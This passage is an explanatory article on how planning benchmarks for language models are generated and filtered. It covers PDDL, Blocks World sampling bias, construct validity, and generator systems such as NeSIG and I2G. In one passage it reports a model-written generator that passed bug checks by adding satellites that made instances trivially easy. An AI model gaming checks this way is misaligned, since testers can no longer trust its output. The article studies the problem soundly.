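# Procedurally generated and manually filtered benchmarks as measures of AI planning ability

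## Planning problems and what a valid test of planning must show

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, and since about 2022 they have also tested whether large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, can plan. They usually do this with a benchmark, which is a set of problems with a scoring rule. Writing hundreds of planning problems by hand is slow, so for many benchmarks a program generates the problems (procedural generation) and people then discard any that are faulty, ambiguous, trivial or repetitive (manual filtering).

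### A three-block problem

A small example from Blocks World, a toy setting in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Planning researchers have used Blocks World more than any other example because it is clear and simple, though Slaney and Thiébaux acknowledge on their research web page, *Blocks World*, that it has little direct practical significance.

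One planning problem has three blocks, A, B and C. At the start, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A *state* is the full list of facts true at one moment. The starting state here contains six: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, B is clear (nothing sits on it), C is clear, and the hand is empty. An *action* changes the state. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must be true before the hand can perform it, and its *effects* are the facts it adds and deletes. For example, to unstack C from A, the hand must be empty, C must be on A, and C must be clear. Afterwards, A is clear and the hand holds C, and those three preconditions are no longer true. The other actions are picking up a block from the table, putting a held block down on the table, and stacking a held block on a clear one.

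These types of fact and types of action make up the *domain*, which stays the same from problem to problem. Researchers usually write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. The unstacking action looks like this, with a question mark in front of each variable:

```
(:action unstack
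  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The particular blocks, starting state and goal make up an *instance* of the domain:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
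```

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one where the goal facts hold. Six actions solve this instance: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. The order matters. A solver that puts A on B first has to take A off again before it can move B onto C, and a solver that puts B on C straight away buries A under both. Planning researchers call this problem Sussman's anomaly. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, point out that a solver avoids it by moving a block onto its destination only once everything underneath is in its final place.

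### Valid plans and shortest plans

Checking a plan is mechanical. Write $s_0$ for the starting state and $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ for the actions. Each action's preconditions must hold in the state where its turn comes, and the next state follows by removing the facts that the action deletes and adding the ones that it adds:

$$s_{i+1} = (s_i \setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a_i)$$

A plan that runs to the end in this way is executable, and it is valid if the goal also holds in the final state $s_n$. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives both definitions. A *plan validator* is a program that checks both conditions. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes one common validator, VAL, which tries to execute the plan against the preconditions in the PDDL files, then compares the final state with the goal, and returns an error if either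 check fails. VAL assumes that the PDDL files are correct.

Finding a plan is the hard part. A *classical planner* is a program that does this by searching, using the PDDL description and no language model. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a well-known one. It searches forward from the starting state through the states that the available actions would produce, and it uses a heuristic, a rough estimate of each state's distance from the goal, to choose which states to explore first. Some planners are guaranteed to return only valid plans and to find a plan if one exists. Language models offer neither guarantee, so testers check their answers with a validator.

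A valid plan can be longer than necessary. In the three-block problem, a solver could build A on B, take the pair apart and start again, reaching the goal in ten actions. The minimum is six, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. A test that accepts only a shortest plan is much harder than one that accepts any valid plan. Gupta and Nau showed that a Blocks World solver can easily produce a plan at most twice the shortest length by putting every misplaced block on the table, then moving the blocks one by one into their final positions. This method moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move each one at least once.

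Finding a shortest plan, by contrast, is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every instance as the number of blocks grows. The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks, in which several misplaced blocks are in each other's way and the solver has to set one aside on the table. Setting aside one block may resolve several deadlocks at once, and the hard part is choosing the smallest set of blocks that resolves them all. A Blocks World test that accepts any valid plan avoids this difficulty, because a two-sentence recipe is enough to produce one.

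### Why testers generate problems

A model asked how to change a tyre may work out the steps or reproduce them from the many sets of instructions in its training text, and the answer looks the same either way. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) built *PlanBench* because it is hard to tell, on common-sense tasks like this, whether a model is planning or retrieving what it knows about the world. They took domains from the planning competition, stated the rules in the prompt, and used a program to generate the instances.

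PlanBench has four parts. A problem generator produces random instances with objects, a starting state and a goal. A planner supplies reference plans. A translator uses sentence templates to turn the PDDL into English, and turns the model's English plan back into PDDL, where a validator checks it. The original release had 600 Blocks World instances and 285 from Logistics, a domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages. Valmeekam and colleagues used these to build eight kinds of test. Two test planning itself, by asking for any valid plan or for an optimal one. The other six cover related skills such as predicting the result of a sequence of actions, finding the flaw in a bad plan, or replanning after an unexpected change. They also supplied versions of each domain with the meaningful names replaced by misleading words or random strings, so that knowledge about blocks and trucks would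 not help. Early scores were poor, with GPT-4 solving about a third of the ordinary Blocks World instances.

In one worked example, the goal was to put an orange block on a red one, which sat on a blue block and had nothing on top of it. GPT-4 needlessly moved the red block to the table first and used six actions, where the reference plan used four. The validator accepted the plan, so it counted as a success, but it would have failed the test that requires an optimal plan.

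One advantage of generated problems is that they can be marked automatically in this way. Testers can also produce new instances if they worry that published ones are in a model's training data, and can make problems harder by adding objects. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used all three advantages in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They noted that PlanBench's Blocks World instances had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 actions. They generated 360 new instances across eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocks World. In the 2026 version of their results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of these instances than the best classical planner in the comparison.

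### From a score to an ability

If a model solves 90% of a generated problem set, the tester has measured the share of plans that a validator accepted. Whether this score justifies the claim that the model can plan depends on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly skip this inference and report benchmark results as though they were abilities.

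In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review described each benchmark as a phenomenon (for a planning benchmark, planning), a task that stands in for it (Blocks World instances), a metric (the share of valid plans) and a claim. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of its phenomenon. Most articles defined the phenomenon, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

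A better approach comes from educational testing, where Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the argument from scores to conclusions rather than of the test alone. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt this to machine learning by separating the inferences from a score to further items of the same kind, to other benchmarks, and to the task in the abstract. Each inference has its own conditions. They borrow Kane's image of a bridge with several spans, where one failing span can be enough to bring down the conclusion. For generated planning problems, the argument has four spans.

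First, the instances must be sound. Each one has to describe a possible situation, have a solution, and mean the same in English as in PDDL. Errors in the generator or the translation can break these conditions. If a goal demands both A on B and B on A, no plan exists, so every model fails, and the failure looks like a weakness of the models. If the goal already holds at the start, an empty plan passes. A validator can't catch these errors because it checks plans only against the files it receives, which may describe the wrong problem. The answer format can also lead to faulty marking. Valmeekam and colleagues, for example, counted a response as incorrect whenever their program could not reasonably extract a plan from it. All these faults can make the score wrong before anyone generalizes from it, so checking the instances is the natural job for human filtering.

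Second, the instances must fairly sample the problems the tester has in mind. A random generator can meet one of the conditions Freiesleben and Zezulka list for generalizing from a score, that instances be drawn independently from a single distribution. But the generator and any later filtering determine that distribution, which may be weighted heavily towards short, easy or near-identical problems. Three blocks, for example, allow thirteen arrangements: one with every block on the table, six with a pair and a single block, and six full towers. That makes 156 instances in which start and goal are two different complete arrangements, but only 26 if the labels on the blocks are ignored. A benchmark could contain all 156 and be far less varied than its size suggests. Bean and colleagues give a parallel from mathematics, where problems from a calculator-free exam use numbers chosen to keep the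 arithmetic simple, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers.

Third, success must require planning. Contamination threatens this requirement even if a model has never met the test instances, since it may have trained on the same domain or on other problems from the same generator. Any regularity in the generator's output that lets a model reach valid plans by a shortcut is also a threat. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why the score cannot show whether a model planned. Many descriptions of a success fit the same test items and predict different results only on items outside the test. "Finds plans", "clears everything onto the table and rebuilds" and "has learned what this generator's solutions look like" could all describe a model with a perfect Blocks World score, and more problems from the same generator may not help to distinguish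 them. It is also debatable where planning stops and shortcuts begin. Two people could produce identical plans with the clear-the-table recipe, though one who worked it out unaided has surely done some planning and one who read it in Gupta and Nau has perhaps done very little.

Fourth, success must carry over to other planning tasks, or the tester should limit the claim to the domain tested, because the skill may be narrow. In Blocks World, the solver knows every relevant fact and every action works as described. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PLANET*, survey planning benchmarks that range from household chores to web navigation and trip scheduling, and stress that planners often face limited resources, incomplete information or changing conditions. When a test leaves out important parts of an ability, psychologists call this construct underrepresentation. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing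 Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that to avoid this, test designers first need a theory of how the ability relates to narrower tasks and to neighbouring abilities. In the theory of human intelligence that he takes as a starting point, planning tasks such as multistep search are only one ingredient of reasoning. No comparable theory of planning in language models is widely accepted, so which tasks a planning score should predict is partly a matter of choice.

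The evidence for each step must also concern the same thing. Reynolds warns that two well-supported inferences do not automatically form a supported chain, because one study's conclusion may not be the next study's starting point. For example, one team may verify the instances of a five-block test, while another finds that scores on a hundred-block test predict success in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. Even if both teams are right, these findings don't show that five-block scores predict success in Logistics.

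## How programs generate planning problems

The program that generates a benchmark's instances largely determines whether they are sound and whether they sample the domain fairly. A generator usually takes a size setting, such as the number of blocks, and a random seed, which fixes all the random choices so that others can reproduce the output. Most generators are written for a single domain, but researchers have also built methods that work for many domains, using random walks, logic solvers or machine learning.

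### What PDDL leaves out

A PDDL domain file has no place for rules about which starting states and goals make sense, so every generator needs its own. With three blocks, the Blocks World domain from the previous section has 19 possible facts: nine of the form "x is on y" (including each block on itself), three each for blocks being on the table, clear or held, and one for the empty hand. PDDL permits any subset of these facts as a starting state, which gives $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible starting states. Only 13 of them describe a physically possible arrangement of the blocks with the hand empty. In many of the others, A rests on itself, or A is on B while B is on A.

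The domain file works without such rules as long as the starting state is legal, because no action turns a proper arrangement of blocks into an improper one. But somebody has to supply that legal state, and Akgün, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Instance Generation for Automated Planning*, call the chance of producing a valid instance by picking facts at random negligibly small. In one of their example domains, robots paint floor tiles, and an instance lists which tile is above, below, left or right of which. If tile 1 is above tile 2, then tile 2 must be below tile 1, and all these facts together must describe a grid. Akgün and colleagues explain that standard PDDL cannot express some conditions of this kind, such as a map being connected.

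The rules therefore end up in the generator's code. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (Müller, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into legality constraints, which every meaningful instance must meet (a truck is in exactly one place), and subset constraints, which pick out the instances a tester wants (the goal is a single tower). Hand-written generators tend to mix the two without stating either. Müller and colleagues point out that researchers making claims about a whole domain have had to use phrases like "the set of instances that can be generated by generator X". A benchmark score is likewise limited to the instances its generator can produce. If a Logistics generator put every package at an airport, the score would cover only airport deliveries, and the domain file would not show this restriction.

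### Hand-written generators

*PDDL Generators*, by Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann, collects generators for 60 domains, some of which supplied instances for the International Planning Competition. Many of the generators are very simple. In Ferry, a boat carries cars between locations one at a time, and the generator picks a random start and destination for each car. A solution always exists because the boat can sail from any location to any other.

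Other generators need more care to avoid impossible problems. In Assembly, the task is to put together an object from parts, some of which have parts of their own. The generator builds a random tree of parts and adds random requirements about which part goes in before which. The task would be impossible if two parts each had to go in before the other, so the program first puts the parts in an arbitrary order and allows only requirements that agree with it. This rules out such conflicts by construction, but other generators may guarantee less. In Cavediving, some divers refuse to work once a diver they distrust has worked, and the generator has a setting that can produce unsolvable instances by making the distrust circular.

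Finding out exactly which instances a generator can produce requires reading its code, which is not always well documented or maintained. In the notes on the Elevators generator, the writer says they do not know who wrote the code. The Crewplanning generator no longer builds because a module is missing.

Researchers also use this collection to test language models. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) uses its generator for Barman, a robot bartender domain, and varies the numbers of shot glasses, ingredients and cocktails from one to nine. Testers control difficulty mainly through settings like these, but settings that once worked can become too easy. Torralba, Seipp and Sievers found in *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (2021) that steady progress in planners had left some old competition instances inadequate. Their tool, Autoscale, runs existing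 generators and selects instances of graded difficulty from the output.

### Sampling bias in Blocks World

Even if every instance is legal and solvable, a generator can produce some kinds far too often. Suppose a program takes three blocks in random order and puts each one either on the table or on a clear block, giving every available option the same chance. This looks fair. The first block must go on the table. The second goes on the table or on the first, with probability 1/2 each. If two blocks are now on the table, the third has three options, and one of them leaves every block on the table. If the first two form a pair, the third has two options, and one of them completes a tower. The probabilities are therefore

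$$P(\text{all on table}) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac16, \qquad P(\text{tower of three}) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14,$$

which leaves 7/12 for a pair and a single block. A uniform sampler, which gives each of the 13 states the same chance, produces a very different mix.

| Arrangement | Number of states | Simple generator | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks on the table | 1 | 1/6 | 1/13 |
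| One pair, one single block | 6 | 7/12 | 6/13 |
| Tower of three | 6 | 1/4 | 6/13 |

With the simple generator, the state with all blocks on the table is four times as likely as any particular tower, which makes the problems easier. If a tester draws both the start and the goal this way, and the goal fixes the position of every block, the shortest plan averages 3.6 actions, compared with 4.5 under uniform sampling. The shortage of full towers gets worse as the number of blocks grows, because each added block has only an even chance of continuing a single tower. With ten blocks, the simple generator builds a full tower once in 512 attempts, while about 6% of all ten-block states are full towers.

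That percentage requires a count of the states. To build any state with $k$ towers, line up all $n$ blocks in a row, which can be done in $n!$ ways, and cut the row into $k$ pieces. There are $n-1$ gaps between blocks and $k-1$ cuts to make. The order of the towers on the table doesn't matter, so divide by $k!$. Adding up over all possible numbers of towers gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{k!}\binom{n-1}{k-1}.$$

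Three blocks have $6+6+1=13$ states, four have 73, and five have 501. Seipp's lecture slides *State-Space Search* (2022) give counts for up to 18 blocks, which have about 589 quadrillion states. At that size, a program can't sample uniformly by listing every state and picking one.

Slaney and Thiébaux wrote BWSTATES to sample Blocksworld states uniformly without listing them all. It weights each choice by the number of complete states that the choice leaves possible. *Random Blocksworld State Generator*, by the programmer ztangent, is a compact version of their algorithm that fixes a minor bug in the original pseudocode. It uses two counts: $s_n$, the number of states with $n$ blocks, and $c_n$, the number of those states in which one particular block, say A, is clear.

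$$c_n = s_{n-1} + (n-1)\,c_{n-1}, \qquad s_n = c_n + (n-1)\,s_{n-1}$$

Both formulas follow from what is directly above and below A. If A is clear, it is either alone on the table, with the other blocks in any of $s_{n-1}$ arrangements, or on top of one of the $n-1$ other blocks, which would otherwise be clear. If A is not clear, one of the $n-1$ other blocks sits on it, and treating those two as a single block leaves $n-1$ blocks to arrange.

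For three blocks, A is clear in 7 of the 13 states, so the program leaves A clear with probability 7/13. In 3 of those 7 states A is on the table, so the program then puts it there with probability 3/7. The remaining blocks, B and C, can stand side by side, or either can be on the other, and the program chooses each of these three arrangements with probability 1/3. It therefore generates the state with all blocks on the table with probability $\frac{7}{13}\cdot\frac{3}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{13}$, and the same kind of calculation gives 1/13 for each of the other twelve states.

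Slaney and Thiébaux describe BWSTATES as "suitable for respectable scientific experiments with planning systems". In *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) they argued that toy domains had fallen into disrepute largely because researchers understood them only superficially and ran poor experiments on them. They wanted to measure the average quality of plans from fast, near-optimal methods, and how hard and easy instances are distributed. A biased generator changes both results, and a researcher unaware of the bias will report a property of the generator as a property of Blocks World.

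The Blocks World generator in the PDDL collection uses their program to draw two random states. The first is the start, and the second becomes the goal after the generator removes everything except the facts about which block is on which. If every block in the second state is on the table, no goal facts remain and an empty plan solves the instance. Because the sampling is uniform, this is rare in all but the smallest problems, with a chance of 1 in 13 for three blocks and 1 in 501 for five.

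Uniform sampling over states is still only one choice of distribution. About 86% of ten-block states have two, three or four towers, so a uniform sample contains few instances with many short towers. Müller and colleagues criticize the 2023 competition's generator for a bias towards small numbers of towers, and much the same criticism would apply to a perfectly uniform sampler. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* varies the number of stacks as well as the number of blocks, which seems reasonable for testing how a model copes with different layouts. To estimate the success rate on a typical ten-block problem, the tester has to define "typical", and a uniform distribution over states is at least a clear definition.

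### Random walks

*Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias* (2011) describes a way to generate goals using the domain's own actions, so testers don't need to write a separate procedure for them. A program draws a starting state and takes $n$ random actions. The goal is some of the facts true in the final state, restricted to types chosen in advance. The problem is always solvable because the random actions form a plan that reaches the goal. A larger $n$ tends to give a harder problem.

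Generating a problem by random walk guarantees only that it is solvable. If the starting state has a truck in two places, the walk will still produce a solvable problem, even though the situation is impossible. Random walks also rarely reach states that require purposeful action. In a grid with keys and locked doors, a walker would have to pick up the right key, carry it to the right door, open it, and do the same at the next door. Random actions are very unlikely to achieve this, so the generated problems hardly ever require opening a series of doors, which may be what a tester cares about.

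Longer walks don't remove the bias either. In Blocks World every action can be undone by another, so a very long random walk visits each state in proportion to the number of actions available there. Consider the states with three blocks and an empty hand. The one state with all the blocks on the table allows three actions, the six states with a pair and a single block allow two each, and the six states with a full tower allow one each. Multiplying states by actions gives weights of 3, 12 and 6. A long walk that ends with an empty hand therefore ends in a full tower with probability 6/21, or 2/7, compared with 6/13 under uniform sampling.

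Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares (2023), in *NeSIG*, measured how easy such problems are. They generated small instances by adding random facts to build a start state and then taking random actions to reach a goal. They measured difficulty by counting the search nodes that classical planners expanded, roughly the number of states whose successors a planner had to examine. In Blocks World, the planners expanded an average of 30 nodes on the random instances and 83 on instances from the hand-written generator. The averages were 5 and 16 in Logistics, and 6 and about 1,200 in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. Only 14% of the random Blocks World starts met all the rules for a sensible state. They still see a use for random generation, because it needs no training and a tester can often make the problems harder just by making them bigger.

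### Solving for legal instances

The rules hidden in generator code could instead be written separately, where people can inspect them and a program can apply them. Grundke, Helmert and Röger (2025) do this in *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning* using answer set programming, in which the user writes logical rules and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them.

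In Blocks World, the rules make a state illegal if, for example, a block is on itself, on two different blocks, or on neither the table nor another block. A state is legal if it breaks none of the rules. Rules can also build on one another. One rule can define "above" as "on, or on something that is above", and another can then forbid any block from being above itself, which excludes loops of any length.

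The tester supplies the number of objects. The solver then chooses which of the possible facts about those objects to include, subject to the domain's rules, and its output is translated back into PDDL as an instance. The same program works for any domain that has a set of rules. Every instance is guaranteed to satisfy those rules, but the rules themselves may be wrong.

The rule language can express any property that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the instance. As far as anyone knows, it is much harder to check whether a Sokoban level has a solution. The competition's Sokoban generator produces only solvable levels. Grundke and colleagues could not express that condition as a rule, so they left the domain out.

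Instance size is the more practical limit. The solver writes out each rule for every combination of objects before searching. The rule that a block can't be on two others involves three blocks, so with 500 blocks it has 125 million versions. Grundke and colleagues allowed 30 minutes and four gigabytes of memory per run. In Blocks World, runs began to time out at 27 blocks, while the 2023 competition had instances with up to 500. The method produced none of the medium or hard Blocks World instances needed to match the competition's test set.

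There were more than enough small instances. One batch contained 1,057 instances with 25 blocks each, and the team needed six. But the solver tends to return similar answers, as Grundke and colleagues explain in their conference slides, so they added a procedure that selects a varied set.

They also trained competition planners that learn from examples, once on the competition's instances and once on instances they had generated. According to the slides, planners trained on competition instances solved an average of 369 of the 810 competition test problems, and planners trained on generated instances solved 354. On the 340 generated test problems, planners trained on competition instances solved 203 and those trained on generated instances solved 209. Each training set gave a slight advantage on tests from the same source.

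All of these methods keep the domain fixed. *Generating SAS+ Planning Tasks of Specified Causal Structure* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2023) describes a method that generates the actions as well. The user specifies which variables should affect which others, for example that a parcel's movements depend on a truck's position, and the program generates random actions until they match that pattern. This produces problems that no one has seen in any form, but with a weaker guarantee that they can be solved. The method guarantees a solution only to a simplified version of each problem, in which a fact stays true once it becomes true. In the real version, the actions also make facts false, so there may be no plan.

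### Learned generators

Random steps produce easy problems, so Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained a program to choose the steps. NeSIG, short for Neuro-Symbolic Instance Generator, builds an instance in two phases. In the first, it starts from an empty state (or, in Sokoban, an empty map) and adds one fact at a time, along with any new objects the fact mentions. It never adds a fact, such as a second location for the same package, that would permanently break a rule. It can check other rules, such as a minimum number of cities, only once the state is complete, and it discards states that break them. In the second phase, it carries out domain actions from the completed state and takes the goal from the state they lead to. As with a random walk, these actions are a solution to the problem.

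Two neural networks make the choices, one for each phase. They learn by reinforcement learning, which means that the program generates many instances, scores them and adjusts the networks towards choices that scored well. The score is

$$r = r_c + \min\left(\frac{r_v}{\theta},\,1\right) r_f .$$

Here $r_c$ is a penalty of $-1$ for a starting state that breaks the rules, $r_f$ is the logarithm of the difficulty, and $r_v$ is the average distance between this instance and the others in its batch, based on features such as the number of facts of each type. An instance earns full credit for difficulty only if its diversity reaches the threshold $\theta$. Without this threshold, the program could generate the same hard problem repeatedly.

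NeSIG's problems were 15.5 times as hard as those from hand-written generators and 8% less diverse. The first figure is the geometric mean of ratios of 3.9 in Blocks World, 4.75 in Logistics and 200 in Sokoban. Without Sokoban it would be 4.3. The Sokoban comparison is also the least informative about existing generators, because the competition's program could not put more than two boxes on a five-by-five map. NeSIG's developers wrote a replacement that placed boxes at random and kept the solvable levels. The journal version, *Automated planning instance generation with neuro-symbolic AI* (2026), reports a smaller gain of 6.8 times across five domains.

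"Harder" here means that certain planners expanded more nodes. Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained NeSIG against one planner and tested it with that planner and two other search methods, so the result isn't specific to one program. But all three rely on heuristics, and an instance for which a heuristic gives poor guidance may not necessarily be hard for a language model. The instances were also tiny, with at most 15 facts in the starting state for Blocks World and Logistics. When the team generated larger ones, NeSIG still produced the harder problems in Blocks World and Sokoban, but in Logistics the hand-written generator did so from 35 facts upwards.

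Optimizing for difficulty may also narrow the range of problems in ways that a diversity score misses. *Learner-Aware Instance Generation for Classical Planning via Neural Networks* (2025), a master's thesis at Aalborg University, reports that planners trained only on NeSIG's instances did well on similar ones but tended to overfit. This evidence is modest, but it agrees with the slight home advantage that Grundke and colleagues found. NeSIG is also slow to train. Müller and colleagues put its training time at two to six days, and they instead had a language model write an ordinary generator program.

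## Generators written by language models

In Müller and colleagues' system, I2G (Instance Generator Generation), a language model writes the generator in Python. Ordinary software then tests the output, returns faults to the model for repair, and discards any bad instances that remain. Other developers have a model write the problems directly, which allows much more realistic tasks, but a program can check far less of the result.

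### Inputs and prompt

The user gives I2G a PDDL domain file, a Python script that tests whether an instance is legal and, optionally, subset constraints. The legality rules of a domain don't change, so someone writes that script once. Subset constraints change with the purpose of the test, so Müller and colleagues write them as short formulas in first-order logic, the formal language of "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a tester wants Blocks World instances that start with every block on the table and end in a single tower. The formula is

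$$\forall b\;\text{on-table}_I(b)\;\wedge\;\exists b\,\big(\text{clear}_G(b)\wedge\forall c\,(\text{clear}_G(c)\rightarrow c=b)\big),$$

where $I$ marks facts in the starting state and $G$ marks facts in the goal. The second half requires exactly one clear block in the goal, which means one tower. By default, I2G counts a goal fact as true only if the goal lists it. Otherwise a constraint such as "some package must end up in a truck" would hold for a goal that never mentions trucks, since a goal leaves open whatever it doesn't list.

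The language model is prompted to write a single Python class with a function that takes a size and a random seed and returns an instance, or nothing if no instance of that size exists. The program must also be fast and cover as much of the range of permitted instances as possible.

### Testing and repair

I2G runs the program many times at several sizes and applies these checks in order:

| Type of bug | What I2G checks | What the model gets back |
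|---|---|---|
| Code | The program loads, runs without crashing and finishes in time | Python's error message, or a note about the time limit |
| Instance file | A PDDL parser accepts the file, and it has the requested number of objects | The parser's message, or the two numbers |
| Quality | The goal is not already true, and a heuristic doesn't rule out reaching it | A note saying which check failed |
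| Constraint | The instance passes the legality script and satisfies the subset formulas | The script's messages, or a list of conflicting statements |

Z3, a theorem prover from Microsoft, checks the subset formulas. I2G lists every possible fact about the instance's objects, marks each as true or false, and gives Z3 this list along with the formula. If these statements contradict one another, the instance breaks the constraint, and Z3 returns a smaller group of them that conflict on their own. This group gives the model much more information than a bare failure would. If C starts on A, for example, the group might contain only the rule that every block starts on the table and the fact that C does not.

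The next prompt includes a few failed attempts that together cover every type of failure. If at least half of the instances were sound, the model also receives statistics on their variety and on the program's speed, and I2G asks it to improve both. Otherwise, the model receives only the failed attempts. The loop continues until a time limit, set to ten minutes in the experiments.

### Measuring diversity

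A generator could pass every test by storing one correct instance of each size and always returning it. Each random choice can introduce a bug, so removing variety would help a model that is asked only to remove bugs.

Something similar happened in an earlier system from the same group, which had a language model modify existing generators. In *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues kept whichever version had the fewest bugs and did not measure diversity. For Satellite, a domain in which satellites calibrate instruments and take pictures, they asked for instances where at least one satellite starts with an instrument switched on. After three rounds, the model's program had no bugs. But for every picture in the goal, it also added a satellite with a suitable instrument that could be calibrated in exactly the right direction, which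 the constraint neither required nor ruled out. These extra satellites made the instances much easier, and two of the three planning methods compared solved nearly all of them.

I2G therefore gives each program a diversity score. It describes every sound instance by the number of objects, starting facts and goal facts of each type, and by a heuristic estimate of the distance to the goal. It pools the instances from all the candidate programs, then subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation so that features with large values don't dominate.

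Some features change together. Putting a block from the table onto another one removes an "on the table" fact, adds an "on" fact and removes a "clear" fact, so one action would count three times. I2G removes most of this repetition with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with fewer, uncorrelated combinations. It keeps enough combinations to preserve 95% of the variance.

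Each instance is now a point in space. If program $i$ produced $m$ sound instances of size $n$, at points $y_1,\dots,y_m$, its diversity at that size is the mean distance between pairs, and its overall score is the average over the set $N$ of test sizes:

$$\mathrm{MPD}_{i,n}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\lVert y_a-y_b\rVert,\qquad D_i=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\in N}\mathrm{MPD}_{i,n}.$$

I2G compares instances only with others of the same size. A tower of ten blocks has 9 "on" facts and a tower of twenty has 19, so if I2G mixed sizes, a program that built only single towers would look varied just because the tester had asked for different sizes. As its final program, I2G selects the candidate with the highest $D_i$ among those that returned the largest number of sound instances.

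The score depends on counts, so it misses a lot of structure. A Blocks World state with $n$ blocks in $k$ towers always has $k$ blocks on the table, $k$ clear blocks and $n-k$ "on" facts. The score therefore does not distinguish two towers of three blocks from a tower of five beside a single block, unless their heuristic estimates differ. For starting states in this domain, it mostly measures variation in the number of towers. Averaging over pairs also favours extremes. If a program gave half its starting states the fewest possible towers and the other half the most, the average difference between two states would be about half the full range, compared with a third if the number of towers were spread evenly. The repair prompt includes an instruction not to optimise the statistics blindly, but the final choice still depends on the score.

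### Soundness, diversity and speed

Müller and colleagues tested I2G on the ten domains of the 2023 planning competition's learning track. For each domain, they produced one program with subset constraints and one without. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, for every domain except Sokoban, where they used the larger GPT-5.4 mini. The model calls cost about four dollars in total. In testing, with 20 attempts at each of ten sizes, all 20 selected programs produced only sound instances.

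Without subset constraints, the programs were more diverse than the competition's hand-written generators in six domains and less diverse in four. The Blocks World program scored more than nine times as high as the competition's generator, mainly because it varied the number of towers much more. The largest drop was 42%, in Floortile, where robots paint tiles. The model's program always used a single robot and varied the grid's shape less.

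I2G was also far faster than the answer set programming method of Grundke and colleagues. Both teams tried to produce instances matching the sizes in the competition's test sets in every domain except Sokoban. The success rates below are averages over these nine domains, and the times cover only successful attempts.

| Test set | Average number of objects | I2G | Grundke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
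| Easy | 33 | 100%, 21 seconds | 89%, 7 hours |
| Medium | 236 | 100%, 2 minutes | 36%, 43 hours |
| Hard | 1,125 | 99%, 1 hour | 0% |

Müller and colleagues took the second set of results from the earlier team's published data, so the two methods may have run on different computers, but that could hardly explain gaps this large. Subset constraints slowed I2G considerably, so that the hard set took nine hours, and the success rate fell to 73% in Spanner and 43% in Rovers. A program that never fails with 15 to 60 objects can evidently fail with a thousand.

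NeSIG, the reinforcement-learning generator, needed between 26 and 221 seconds to produce 100 small instances, while I2G needed six or seven seconds. This comparison is less fair, because NeSIG is designed to generate difficult problems and I2G has no difficulty target.

### What the guarantee covers

I2G returns an instance only if it passes all the tests, and Müller and colleagues describe such instances as guaranteed sound. The guarantee is weakest on solvability. I2G's heuristic simplifies the problem as Katz and colleagues' method does, by assuming that facts never become false. It rejects an instance only if even the simplified problem has no plan, so some unsolvable instances can pass.

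In Spanner, a worker walks along a line of locations, picking up single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. With two nuts and one spanner the task is impossible, but the instance passes because the spanner can be reused in the simplified problem. A rule requiring at least as many spanners as nuts would reject this instance, but someone has to think of that rule, and in general no efficient test can tell whether any given instance of a domain is solvable.

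The constraints can also be wrong. For one set of Spanner instances, Müller and colleagues wanted at most one spanner at each location. One of their formulas requires only that, for each location, there is some spanner that, if it is there, is the only one there. Any spanner at a different location satisfies this, so two spanners could share a location as long as a third was elsewhere. A second formula expresses the rule correctly, so the mistake did no harm. With only the first formula, Z3 would have accepted the bad instances, because it checks only the formulas it is given. This is one reason for people to review the constraints.

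### Testing on a chosen subset

Testing on a subset of instances can reveal differences that are not visible across the full range. Müller and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini to solve problems in Transport, where vehicles deliver packages over a road network. On unrestricted instances, both models' success rates fell quickly towards zero as the number of objects grew, which would suggest that neither model can plan in Transport except on small problems.

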